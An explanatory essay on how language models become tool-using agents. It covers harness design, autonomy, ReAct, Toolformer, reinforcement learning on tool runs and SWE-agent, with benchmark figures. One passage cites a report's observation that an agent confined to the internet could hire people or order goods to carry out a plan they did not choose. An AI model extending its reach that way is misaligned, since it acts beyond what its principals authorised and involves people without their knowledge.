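# How tool use and connection to other systems turn language models into agents that act

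## Producing content and taking action: the distinction and the basic loop

Generative AI is software that produces content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to an input. Its best-known form is the large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text and answers written requests with more text. In the industry, "AI agent" now usually means such a model connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as running a program, filling in a web form or paying a bill. Agents are much older than language models. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) go back to 1950, when the information theorist Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that learned its way through a maze by trial and error. They date the current excitement about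 agents to 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI connected a language model to software that let users give it a goal to carry out instead of asking it for advice.

A shop manager asks a language model to draft a reply to a customer whose parcel is late. The model writes the email, and the manager corrects a date, pastes the text into a mail program and sends it. If the same model has a tool that sends mail, it still responds to the request by generating text, but the text names the tool and supplies a recipient, a subject line and a body. A program around the model reads that text and sends the email, so the customer may receive it with the wrong date before the manager has looked at it.

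The model is the same in both cases. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are unchanged, and it still only generates text. (Developers now also train models to write such requests well, but the email example does not depend on it.) The difference is in the surrounding software, which now has a connection to a mail server and an instruction to use it whenever the model's output has the right form. Toner and colleagues drew a similar lesson from AutoGPT and related early agents. These usually got stuck and were of little practical use, but they showed that the gap between generating text and taking action may be much smaller than people had assumed.

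### The parts of an agent and the loop that joins them

Because the model alone does not determine what happens, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research up to August 2026, take as their unit of study a "configured system" with four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model, which many authors call scaffolding. It assembles the model's input, offers the model tools, executes the model's requests, keeps memory and credentials, and sets limits. A tool is a function that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. E is the environment, which is whatever the agent's actions read or change. For the email agent, that includes the mail account and the customer's inbox. U is the principal, the user or institution that supplies the goal and the authority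 to pursue it. In this example, the principal is the shop manager.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, use a shorter formula: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. That is enough for an engineer who wants to build one. It leaves out the two parts that settle how much the result matters, since the same model and harness can work on a disposable test account or on a company's real one, for someone entitled to give the order or for someone who is not. Zhu and Cai also keep a further group outside the formula altogether. The customer who receives the email has delegated nothing and operates nothing, but bears the consequences, and in their view people in that position need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

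The parts work together in a loop. The principal gives a goal. The harness passes it to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model generates text that names an action. The harness checks the request against its limits and executes it. The action changes something in the environment or returns information, and the harness adds that result, called the observation, to the model's next input. The model then generates the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops the loop.

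Repetition makes the loop both powerful and fragile. Toner and colleagues point out that if an agent may fail at each step, longer tasks are less likely to succeed. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, a 20-step task succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. At the CSET workshop in May 2024, participants asked one agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. When an action produces an error message, the agent receives it as an observation and can correct the fault with its next action. But a library website that accepts a reservation for the wrong book sends back a confirmation, not an error. For this reason, Zhu and Cai want verification to compare the observed state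 of the environment with the goal, rather than ask the same model whether it believes it has succeeded.

### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

People often describe one system as "more agentic" than another. Zhu and Cai write that the phrase can refer to at least four different changes, none of which implies the others: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task, or a more consequential environment. Three properties are especially important to distinguish when comparing agents in use.

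Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives this definition and grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that autonomy is a design decision, the paper keeps its example agent's model, tools, computer and task the same at every level. The agent has a desktop computer and four tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing), and its task is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and runs the searches, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand. At the middle level, the agent plans the work and does the reading, and it consults the user about direction.

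Goal complexity concerns what the principal asks for. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from a single aim that an agent can pursue directly to goals that it must break into many subgoals, put in order and trade off against one another. They suggest the length of the plan a task requires as a rough measure. Constraints also add complexity, so "achieve X without letting Y happen" is harder than "achieve X".

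An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. Feng and colleagues discuss this as "agency" and give two examples of how it can differ from autonomy. An agent that can call only a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy and a very small action space. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has low autonomy and a large action space.

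The email agent shows how each property can increase without the others. Suppose it has three tools, for reading, drafting and sending mail, and asks the manager for confirmation before sending each message. If the manager turns off the confirmation, the agent's autonomy increases, but its tools and task stay the same. If the manager keeps the confirmation on and asks the agent to settle a dispute among a customer, a courier and a supplier without conceding a refund, the goal becomes far more complex, but the agent can still only read, draft and send. If the manager adds a tool that issues refunds, the action space expands, even if the agent's only task that day is to write a routine apology.

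Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems on scales from 0 to 5, and their results support this. They score "efficacy" instead of the action space. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Simulated environments count least, physical ones count most, and "mediated" ones, where effects on the outside world pass through people, fall in between.

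| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, so it scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy, but it scores lower on both other scales. The car and the tool-using Claude model have equal scores for goal complexity and differ on the other two properties. These scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements about systems that are now several years old, not measurements, and the change from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude reflects both a better model and added tools. People conflate the three properties because they tend to rise together in practice, as they do between those two systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that memory lets an agent carry out longer sequences of action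 and that access to outside knowledge can make more complex goals feasible. The properties are separable, but they are unlikely to stay separate unless developers deliberately keep them that way.

One such choice is how much freedom to allow a capable agent. Under the governance framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), organisations first assess an agent's technical capability and then decide how much autonomy to permit. The assessment informs that decision but does not determine it. An organisation can err by giving a strong model no authority to act or, as Zhu and Cai warn, by giving a weak one broad credentials. The second mistake is more dangerous.

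### What counts as an agent

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted, and the disagreement is partly about substance. Toner and colleagues list four characteristics that a system can have to varying degrees: complex goals, a complex environment, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. They don't draw a line between agents and other systems. Direct action means that the system acts in its environment itself instead of giving a person information or recommendations to act on. A chatbot that advises a human hacker scores low on direct action. A system that wins a staged hacking contest unaided scores higher, and one that plans and carries out a real intrusion on a high-level instruction scores high on all four characteristics.

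Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes an even broader view. "In AI, we have, for decades, viewed all systems as agents," he said in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, adding that some of them are very simple. His textbook with Peter Norvig likewise defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat fits this definition, and so does a chatbot, which takes in a prompt and puts words on a screen. This breadth lets one theory cover game-playing programs, robots and language models. However, distinguishing the model that drafts the email from the system that sends it requires describing their environments and effectors in more detail, which brings Russell's view close to the CSET list.

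*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) instead distinguishes an "AI agent", a single system that uses tools to perform a specific task, from "agentic AI", in which several specialised agents divide a goal among themselves, communicate and share memory. The paper compares a smart thermostat, which holds a set temperature, with a smart home in which separate agents for weather, energy prices, security and scheduling co-ordinate, so that when hot weather is forecast, the house cools itself before electricity becomes expensive. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development now makes much the same distinction in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which treats the two terms as closely related but not interchangeable. There, "agentic AI" generally refers to multiple co-ordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision.

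It is useful to distinguish single agents from groups of agents, because co-ordination raises problems of its own. The scheme is less convincing as a general classification, because it ties the number of agents to the difficulty of the work, and a single agent can do difficult work. Sapkota and colleagues list single-step planning as typical of an AI agent, yet their leading example is a Claude model that operates a computer in a loop, conducts research, and builds and tests software. A lone agent with a company's payment credentials can also do more harm than a team of agents that only exchange summaries. Common usage doesn't follow the split either. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts a single language model integrated with tools as agentic AI, and considers how agentic it is to depend heavily on which tools those are.

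Companies have added to the confusion by defining agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two current definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at three set points and then issues a refund could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to include them as rudimentary agents. The ICO has seen the label applied to chatbots with no connection to outside tools.

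Loose wording causes practical problems. CSIS is concerned about military procurement, where a buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may receive a glorified chatbot or, worse, a system with more autonomy than anyone realised. It proposes asking where a system sits in an organisation's work, what it can initiate without approval and who answers for the result. These questions concern the whole arrangement of model, harness, environment and principal, and they can be answered even when people disagree about whether the system is an agent. Among the rival criteria, direct action is the one that separates the two email systems, but it is also the most open to challenge.

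### Content that acts through its readers

Producing content is hard to separate from taking action because words already have effects. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot's wrong answer cost first a passenger and then an airline several hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied in time. The airline refused because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel.

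Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is evidence about automated statements in general, not about language models in particular. The objection still holds, because if a false statement can cost a company money, then the model that drafts the email also acts on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this by giving ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy, rather than a 0, because it influences what people think and decide.

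The chatbot's sentence led to a loss only after a person read it, believed it and paid for two flights. An agent with a booking tool doesn't need that person, because the harness executes the purchase as soon as the model generates the request. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, calls this property "directness of impact", meaning that the system's actions can affect the world with little or no human mediation. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* gives the example of a generative application that lists the wrong restaurants, compared with an agent that books a table at the wrong one, which leaves both the customer and the restaurant with an unwanted booking.

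This reply is sound, but a human reader who could stop an error often doesn't. Moffatt did not catch the chatbot's error, and was not to blame. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. People can also still be involved once an agent can act. Toner and colleagues note that an agent confined to the internet could still hire workers through online platforms or order physical goods, so that people carry out the last stage of a plan they had no part in choosing.

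Producing content and taking action are hardest to tell apart when an agent must ask before it acts. A manager who presses "send" on a model's draft does nearly the same thing as one who presses "approve" on an agent's proposed message, and either may click without reading. But if the manager stops taking part, the draft is never sent, whereas the agent is already connected to the mail server and can send every later message unread once someone changes one setting in the harness.

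## ReAct and Toolformer: how a language model comes to call tools

The email agent can send a message because its harness treats part of the model's text as a tool call, which is a request to run a program. Suppose the shop manager adds two tools, one that finds an order in the shop's records and one that checks a parcel with the courier. A customer then writes to ask where order 4417 is. The agent needs two calls to answer, because the courier identifies parcels by tracking number and the customer gave only an order number.

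### One question, two tool calls

The harness first puts a description of each tool into the model's input, next to the customer's message. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and the form they must take:

```
find_order: Find an order in the shop's records.
    order_id: text, four digits
track_parcel: Get the courier's latest status for a parcel.
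    tracking_number: text, nine digits
```

*RODS* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for agents, treats this documentation as part of the agent's first observation. The documentation is the only information the model has about a tool that did not appear in training. If a description is vague, the model may call the wrong tool or make up a delivery date without calling any.

Here the model generates a correct call:

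```
{"tool": "find_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

Nothing has happened in the shop's records yet. The harness compares the call with the schema, which catches a tool that does not exist, a missing argument or broken formatting. It does not catch a slip such as "4471", which also has four digits and may be another customer's order. If the call passes, the harness runs the search. The database may be down or may hold no such order, and then the result is an error message. Otherwise the harness adds the record to the model's input:

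```
{"order_id": "4417", "shipped": "2 December",
 "tracking_number": "603518274"}
```

Generation resumes from there. The model's input now contains the customer's message, the first call and its result, so the model can copy the tracking number into a second call:

```
{"tool": "track_parcel",
 "arguments": {"tracking_number": "603518274"}}
```

The harness checks and runs this call in the same way, and adds the courier's reply:

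```
{"status": "held at depot", "expected_delivery": "8 December"}
```

The model then generates ordinary text: "Your parcel is at the courier's depot and should reach you on 8 December." This text contains no call, so the harness treats it as the final answer and ends the loop. The model can still give the wrong date or repeat an earlier call, and the courier's status may be out of date.

*PACT* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, writes a run like this as a sequence:

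τ = (u₁, a₁, o₁, u₂, a₂, o₂, …, y)

Each u is the reasoning that the model generates before a call, each a is a call, each o is the call's result, and y is the final answer. The parcel run has two calls, and the example leaves out the reasoning. The model generates everything except the results, which come from the environment. A run can also end without an answer if it reaches the harness's limit on the number of calls.

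A language model trained only to continue text is not especially likely to produce sequences that call tools. Researchers have tried three ways to make it do so: showing it examples in its prompt, training it to imitate examples, and rewarding it for runs that succeed.

### ReAct: examples in the prompt

The prompting approach needs no training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied it to PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They wrote out a few complete solutions by hand, put them in the prompt and let the model continue in the same pattern. Each solution mixed "thoughts", such as a plan or a note on what a search had turned up, with actions and the observations that followed. Formally, they enlarged the agent's action space from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action in L. It changes nothing outside the model and returns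 no observation, but it stays in the context and affects what the model generates next.

Two of the four tasks tested knowledge. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. For these, the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. The other two tasks required longer sequences of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent must carry out instructions such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real product listings, where the agent must buy an item that fits a description.

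To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of acting, Yao and colleagues made the competing prompts by deleting parts of their own examples. One version kept the thoughts and removed the actions and observations. Another kept the actions and removed the thoughts. The scores are percentages of tasks that the model got right:

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
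| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct combined with majority vote | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |

(The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, and the last row gives the better of two ways of combining the methods.)

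ReAct beat acting without reasoning on every task, and by a wide margin on the two longer ones. It also beat earlier systems trained by imitation, which reached 37 per cent on ALFWorld and 29.1 per cent on WebShop. Human experts reached 59.6 per cent on WebShop.

On HotpotQA, a model using ReAct with access to Wikipedia did slightly worse than the same model reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues examined 200 of these runs by hand to find out why. They found that invented facts or thoughts caused 56 per cent of the failures when the model reasoned from memory, but none of the failures with ReAct. Of ReAct's failures, 47 per cent were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in a loop of repeated thoughts and actions, and in another 23 per cent the search returned nothing useful. Wikipedia made the facts more reliable, but the agent was poor at recovering from bad searches. The combination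 scored best because, on HotpotQA, it fell back on the majority vote when ReAct had no answer after seven steps.

Later work disputed the explanation for the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came mainly from the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, and that small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, could disrupt it. The original set-up is consistent with this, since Yao and colleagues wrote separate ALFWorld examples for each of the six types of task. But the acting-only prompt used the same examples with the thoughts removed, so similarity alone can't explain the gap between 45 and 71 per cent. The finding does suggest that ReAct would work less well on tasks without a matching example.

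Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. With prompting alone, ReAct did worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct did best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the larger model.

### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Paying people to write training examples of tool calls is expensive, and they may misjudge which calls a model needs. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own examples. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of ordinary web text. They used five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator.

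Toolformer's training procedure has four steps. First, a prompt with a few examples gets the model to propose tool calls at points in a text where it assigns a high probability to starting one. Second, a program runs the proposed calls. Third, a filter keeps only the calls whose results make the following text easier for the model to predict. Finally, the remaining calls and their results go into the original text where the model proposed them, and the model trains on this expanded text.

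The filter depends on a measure of how badly the model predicts the text from position i onwards, when some extra text z comes before it:

Lᵢ(z) = − Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁…xⱼ₋₁), for j = i to n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, the short pieces into which the model divides text, and p is the probability the model gives to each token. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call has to help close to where it stands. Schick and colleagues then compare two losses:

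L⁺ = loss with the call and its result

L⁻ = the smaller of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. The second part of L⁻ ensures that a call gets credit only for what the tool returned, since the wording of a question can itself reveal part of the answer.

One of their examples is a sentence that gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. The model proposed asking the question-answering tool for the length, and the tool returned "6,853 km". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic:

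| Next token | Weight | No call | Call, no result | Call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.267 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 853 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| kilometers | 0.133 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| , | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **2.35** | **2.26** | **0.18** |

L⁻ is the smaller of 2.35 and 2.26, so the score is 2.26 − 0.18 = 2.08, which matches the score Schick and colleagues report for the real call. With a threshold of 1, the filter keeps the call. It removed another proposed call, which scored −0.02 for dividing 85 by 23 in a sentence about hospital patients, where the quotient was meaningless. The filter makes mistakes on calls that score between these two. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a pop song but scored 0.92, while a calendar call that correctly placed a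 page of Easter photographs in April scored only 0.33.

After training, the model generates text as usual until it produces the marker that comes before a result. The program then pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. Schick and colleagues tested the trained model both with calls and with calls switched off:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
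|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| DATESET (dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| WebQS (questions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

The two middle columns give the fairest comparison because the weights are the same in both. On arithmetic, training on examples of calculations helped even with the calculator off, but using the calculator helped far more. On TriviaQA, the search engine added only about two points. Schick and colleagues attribute the model's weak question-answering results against GPT-3 to a crude search engine and to the model's inability to rephrase a failed search.

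The Toolformer paper presents its model as one that learns for itself when to call a tool. The results support this only in part, because in these tests the program started a call whenever the marker for a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under that rule, the model made calls for 100 per cent of WebQS questions. With ordinary decoding, it made calls for 8.5 per cent and scored 19.3, barely above its score with no tools.

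A greater limitation is that Toolformer could not have found the customer's parcel. Each call in its training examples appears in isolation, so it had no examples of one tool's output becoming another tool's input, and the tests allowed at most one call per question. ReAct did chain calls, but without the large-scale training that Toolformer had.

### Rewarding whole runs

One way to combine the two is to collect complete multi-step runs and train a model to imitate them. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach of 2023 and 2024. It avoided the delay and cost of long prompts, which had also proved brittle on complex tasks. But a fixed set of demonstrations gives a model little practice in exploring or in recovering from its own errors. Demonstrations are also hard to obtain. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao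 and colleagues, 2025) points out that labeling a photograph is easy, but recording every search, dead end and revision behind a research report is prohibitively expensive.

Reinforcement learning needs only tasks, working tools and a way to score the outcome. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in better attempts more likely. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 as a model that learned this way when and how to call tools while reasoning. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with both this method and many synthetic tool-use runs.

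In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. For the parcel task, a program could check whether the answer gives 8 December. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

R is the reward, and A, the "advantage", sets how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training applies this adjustment to the text the model generated. Some methods explicitly exclude the text the tools returned, since the model did not choose it.

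No one has to specify which calls to make, so the model can find sequences that no demonstrator thought of. The drawback is that the whole run gets a single reward. If a successful attempt included a pointless search, training encourages the search too. And if all eight attempts fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trained agents to operate a computer, ran into both difficulties. Each task gave a single reward of plus or minus 1 for up to 50 steps, and successful calls to the harder tools almost never occurred in the attempts, so training could not reinforce them.

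Researchers have therefore tried to reward individual calls. *TRACE* (2026) uses a frozen reference model to estimate how probable the correct answer is before and after each call, and bases the call's reward on the change. These changes largely cancel out over redundant calls, so an agent gains little by repeating its searches. The method is close to Toolformer's filter, but it measures how much a call helps predict the answer to a task instead of the next few words of a web page.

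Poorly designed rewards of this kind can make an agent worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents for simulated airline customer service and found that naive rewards for each turn lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. After they recalibrated the rewards against data from actual runs, one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, show one way such a failure can happen. They gave a small bonus to correct solutions that ran code early. When all the attempts in a group were correct, GRPO subtracted the reward they shared for correctness and scaled the remaining bonus up to full size. About half of the correct solutions then received a penalty for running code later than average,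 and training collapsed. Lin and Xu fixed this by adding a limited adjustment after calculating the advantage. The model then ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy did not change measurably.

Imitation still has a role in this process. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) first trains a model on demonstrations so that it produces correctly formatted calls, then applies reinforcement learning to whole runs. It also ranks failed runs by how close they came to success, so the model can learn from attempts that don't earn the main reward. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that learning can stall when the model's own attempts are poor, and describes several methods that mix expert runs back in. Demonstrations aren't always necessary, since *TRACE* did without them, but a model that can't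 yet form a valid call has little chance of earning any reward.

This training improves a narrower range of behaviour than the overall scores suggest. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed a small model, Qwen3-4B, in identical situations before and after training and compared the next action it chose. They used two tasks in which they could score single steps, writing code over several turns and a simple navigation game called FrozenLake. The trained model chose a better action than the untrained one in only 46.8 per cent of the coding situations and 42.8 per cent of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. After the same mistake, the trained model completed the coding task 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per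 cent for the untrained one.

ReAct's agent lacked the ability to recover from errors, which matters a great deal over long tasks, where small failure rates per step otherwise compound. But recovery takes extra steps. When Zhu and colleagues cut the number of turns allowed, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. They conclude that higher success over whole runs does not make an agent safer with actions it cannot undo, such as payments or database changes. The step-by-step results come from one small model and two tasks, so larger models may behave differently, but an overall success rate would not show whether they do.

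### What tools add to the same model

A 2026 agent has both a better model and better tools than a 2022 agent, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the tools contribute. Measuring that requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness, as Schick and colleagues did when they disabled Toolformer's tool calls.

Lin and Xu approached the question mathematically. They consider the set of outputs that a model produces with at least some small probability ε in response to a problem x:

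supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Their first theorem states that, for some problems and some ε, this set is strictly larger with a tool than without one. The proof uses a problem whose solution contains a random string of m binary digits that a tool can look up. A model without the tool can only guess the string, so its chance of producing the solution is smaller by a factor of 2ᵐ:

p(without tool) = p(with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

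For example, the customer's tracking number has nine digits, so it has a billion possible values, or about 2³⁰. If the agent with the order tool generates the correct sequence half the time, the same model without the tool would do so about once in two billion attempts.

Lin and Xu's second theorem extends the case for tools beyond lookups to computations that a model might otherwise work through in words. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in prose takes tokens in proportion to the count. For any limit on the length of the text, some problem is large enough that the program fits but the written-out version does not. Without a tool, the model could still describe the method for such a problem, but it could not carry it out within the limit.

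The theorems establish what a model with tools can do, but not how often it matters. Lin and Xu measured this with Qwen3-8B and a Python interpreter on 512 very hard competition mathematics problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. The version with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4 per cent of the set) that the text-only version never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8 per cent) that the text-only version did solve. The theorems assume that a model can always ignore its tool and proceed as before, but the 9 failures suggest that a real model may not do so. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the version with Python was ahead by about 9 percentage points, partly because it used short programs to test conjectures before attempting a proof.

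But some of the gain in this experiment may come from training rather than from Python, because the version with Python had gone through reinforcement learning and the text-only version was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning on text alone often makes a model worse than the original when it has many attempts, so the original is still a reasonable baseline.

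Newer comparisons test the same model with and without tools. The web digest *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The exam consists of 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. The model scored 56.8 per cent by reasoning alone and 64.7 per cent with web search, page retrieval and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites. For Claude Mythos 5, released two months later, a reader in the online discussion *System Card* quotes 59.0 per cent without tools and 64.5 per cent with them. The difference narrowed from 7.9 points to 5.5 because the newer model improved only when working without tools.

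Tools account for only part of these differences. In the April test, the model with tools could also work through up to three million tokens, with the harness condensing the context along the way. An exam on expert knowledge also favours a model without tools, because many of the answers follow from material it saw in training. The location of order 4417 can't be worked out from that material, so even a stronger model would have to guess it without access to the courier's records.

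## SWE-agent and OSWorld: giving a model commands or a screen

The parcel agent can find order 4417 because someone wrote one program that searches the shop's records and another that queries the courier. Much of what people do on a computer has no such program for a model to call. A developer can write commands suited to the work, or connect the model to the screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use. Two research projects from spring 2024 tried these approaches on real software. SWE-agent gave a model typed commands for repairing code, and OSWorld had models operate a desktop computer.

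### Commands written for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) uses SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. Each task consists of a repository and a written report of a real problem in it. The model must change the code to fix the problem, and an attempt succeeds only if all the task's tests pass afterwards.

Earlier systems made a single attempt without running anything. A search program selected files whose wording matched the problem report, and the model wrote its changes based on those files. The best of these systems solved 3.8 per cent of the tasks, while SWE-agent solved 12.47 per cent, or 286 tasks. Those two results come from different models, but SWE-agent also did better when the model was the same. GPT-4 Turbo went from 1.31 to 12.47 per cent, and Claude 3 Opus from 3.79 to 10.46. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent cost $1.59 per task,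 about 12 times the $0.13 cost of the earlier method.

SWE-agent runs the same loop as ReAct, with a thought, a command and a result at every turn. Yang and colleagues found that models struggled to do this in an ordinary Linux shell, the text window in which programmers type commands. Shell commands make it awkward to change a few lines in the middle of a file, and many print nothing when they finish, so the model gets no sign of what it has done. Yang and colleagues wrote a small set of commands to replace the awkward ones and called the result an agent-computer interface.

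SWE-agent's search commands list at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the model receives a suggestion to search more narrowly. A file viewer displays 100 numbered lines at a time. To change lines 404 to 407, the model writes `edit 404:407` followed by the new text. The harness then runs a syntax check, discards the change if it would break the code, and otherwise displays the revised lines. The harness also shortens all but the last five results to one line each, which keeps old file contents out of the model's input.

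To find out which parts mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on a standard subset of 300 tasks. The model's weights were the same throughout:

| Interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0 |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0 |
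| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0 |
| Plain Linux shell | 11.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects are uncertain, but the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance. Without the edit command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use a search-and-replace utility, and neither showed it the result of the change.

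The one-at-a-time search imitated the editors that programmers use, where a person presses "next" until something looks right. The agent tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or filled its context. It did worse with this search than with no search commands at all. An interface that works well for a person can therefore work poorly for a model doing the same job.

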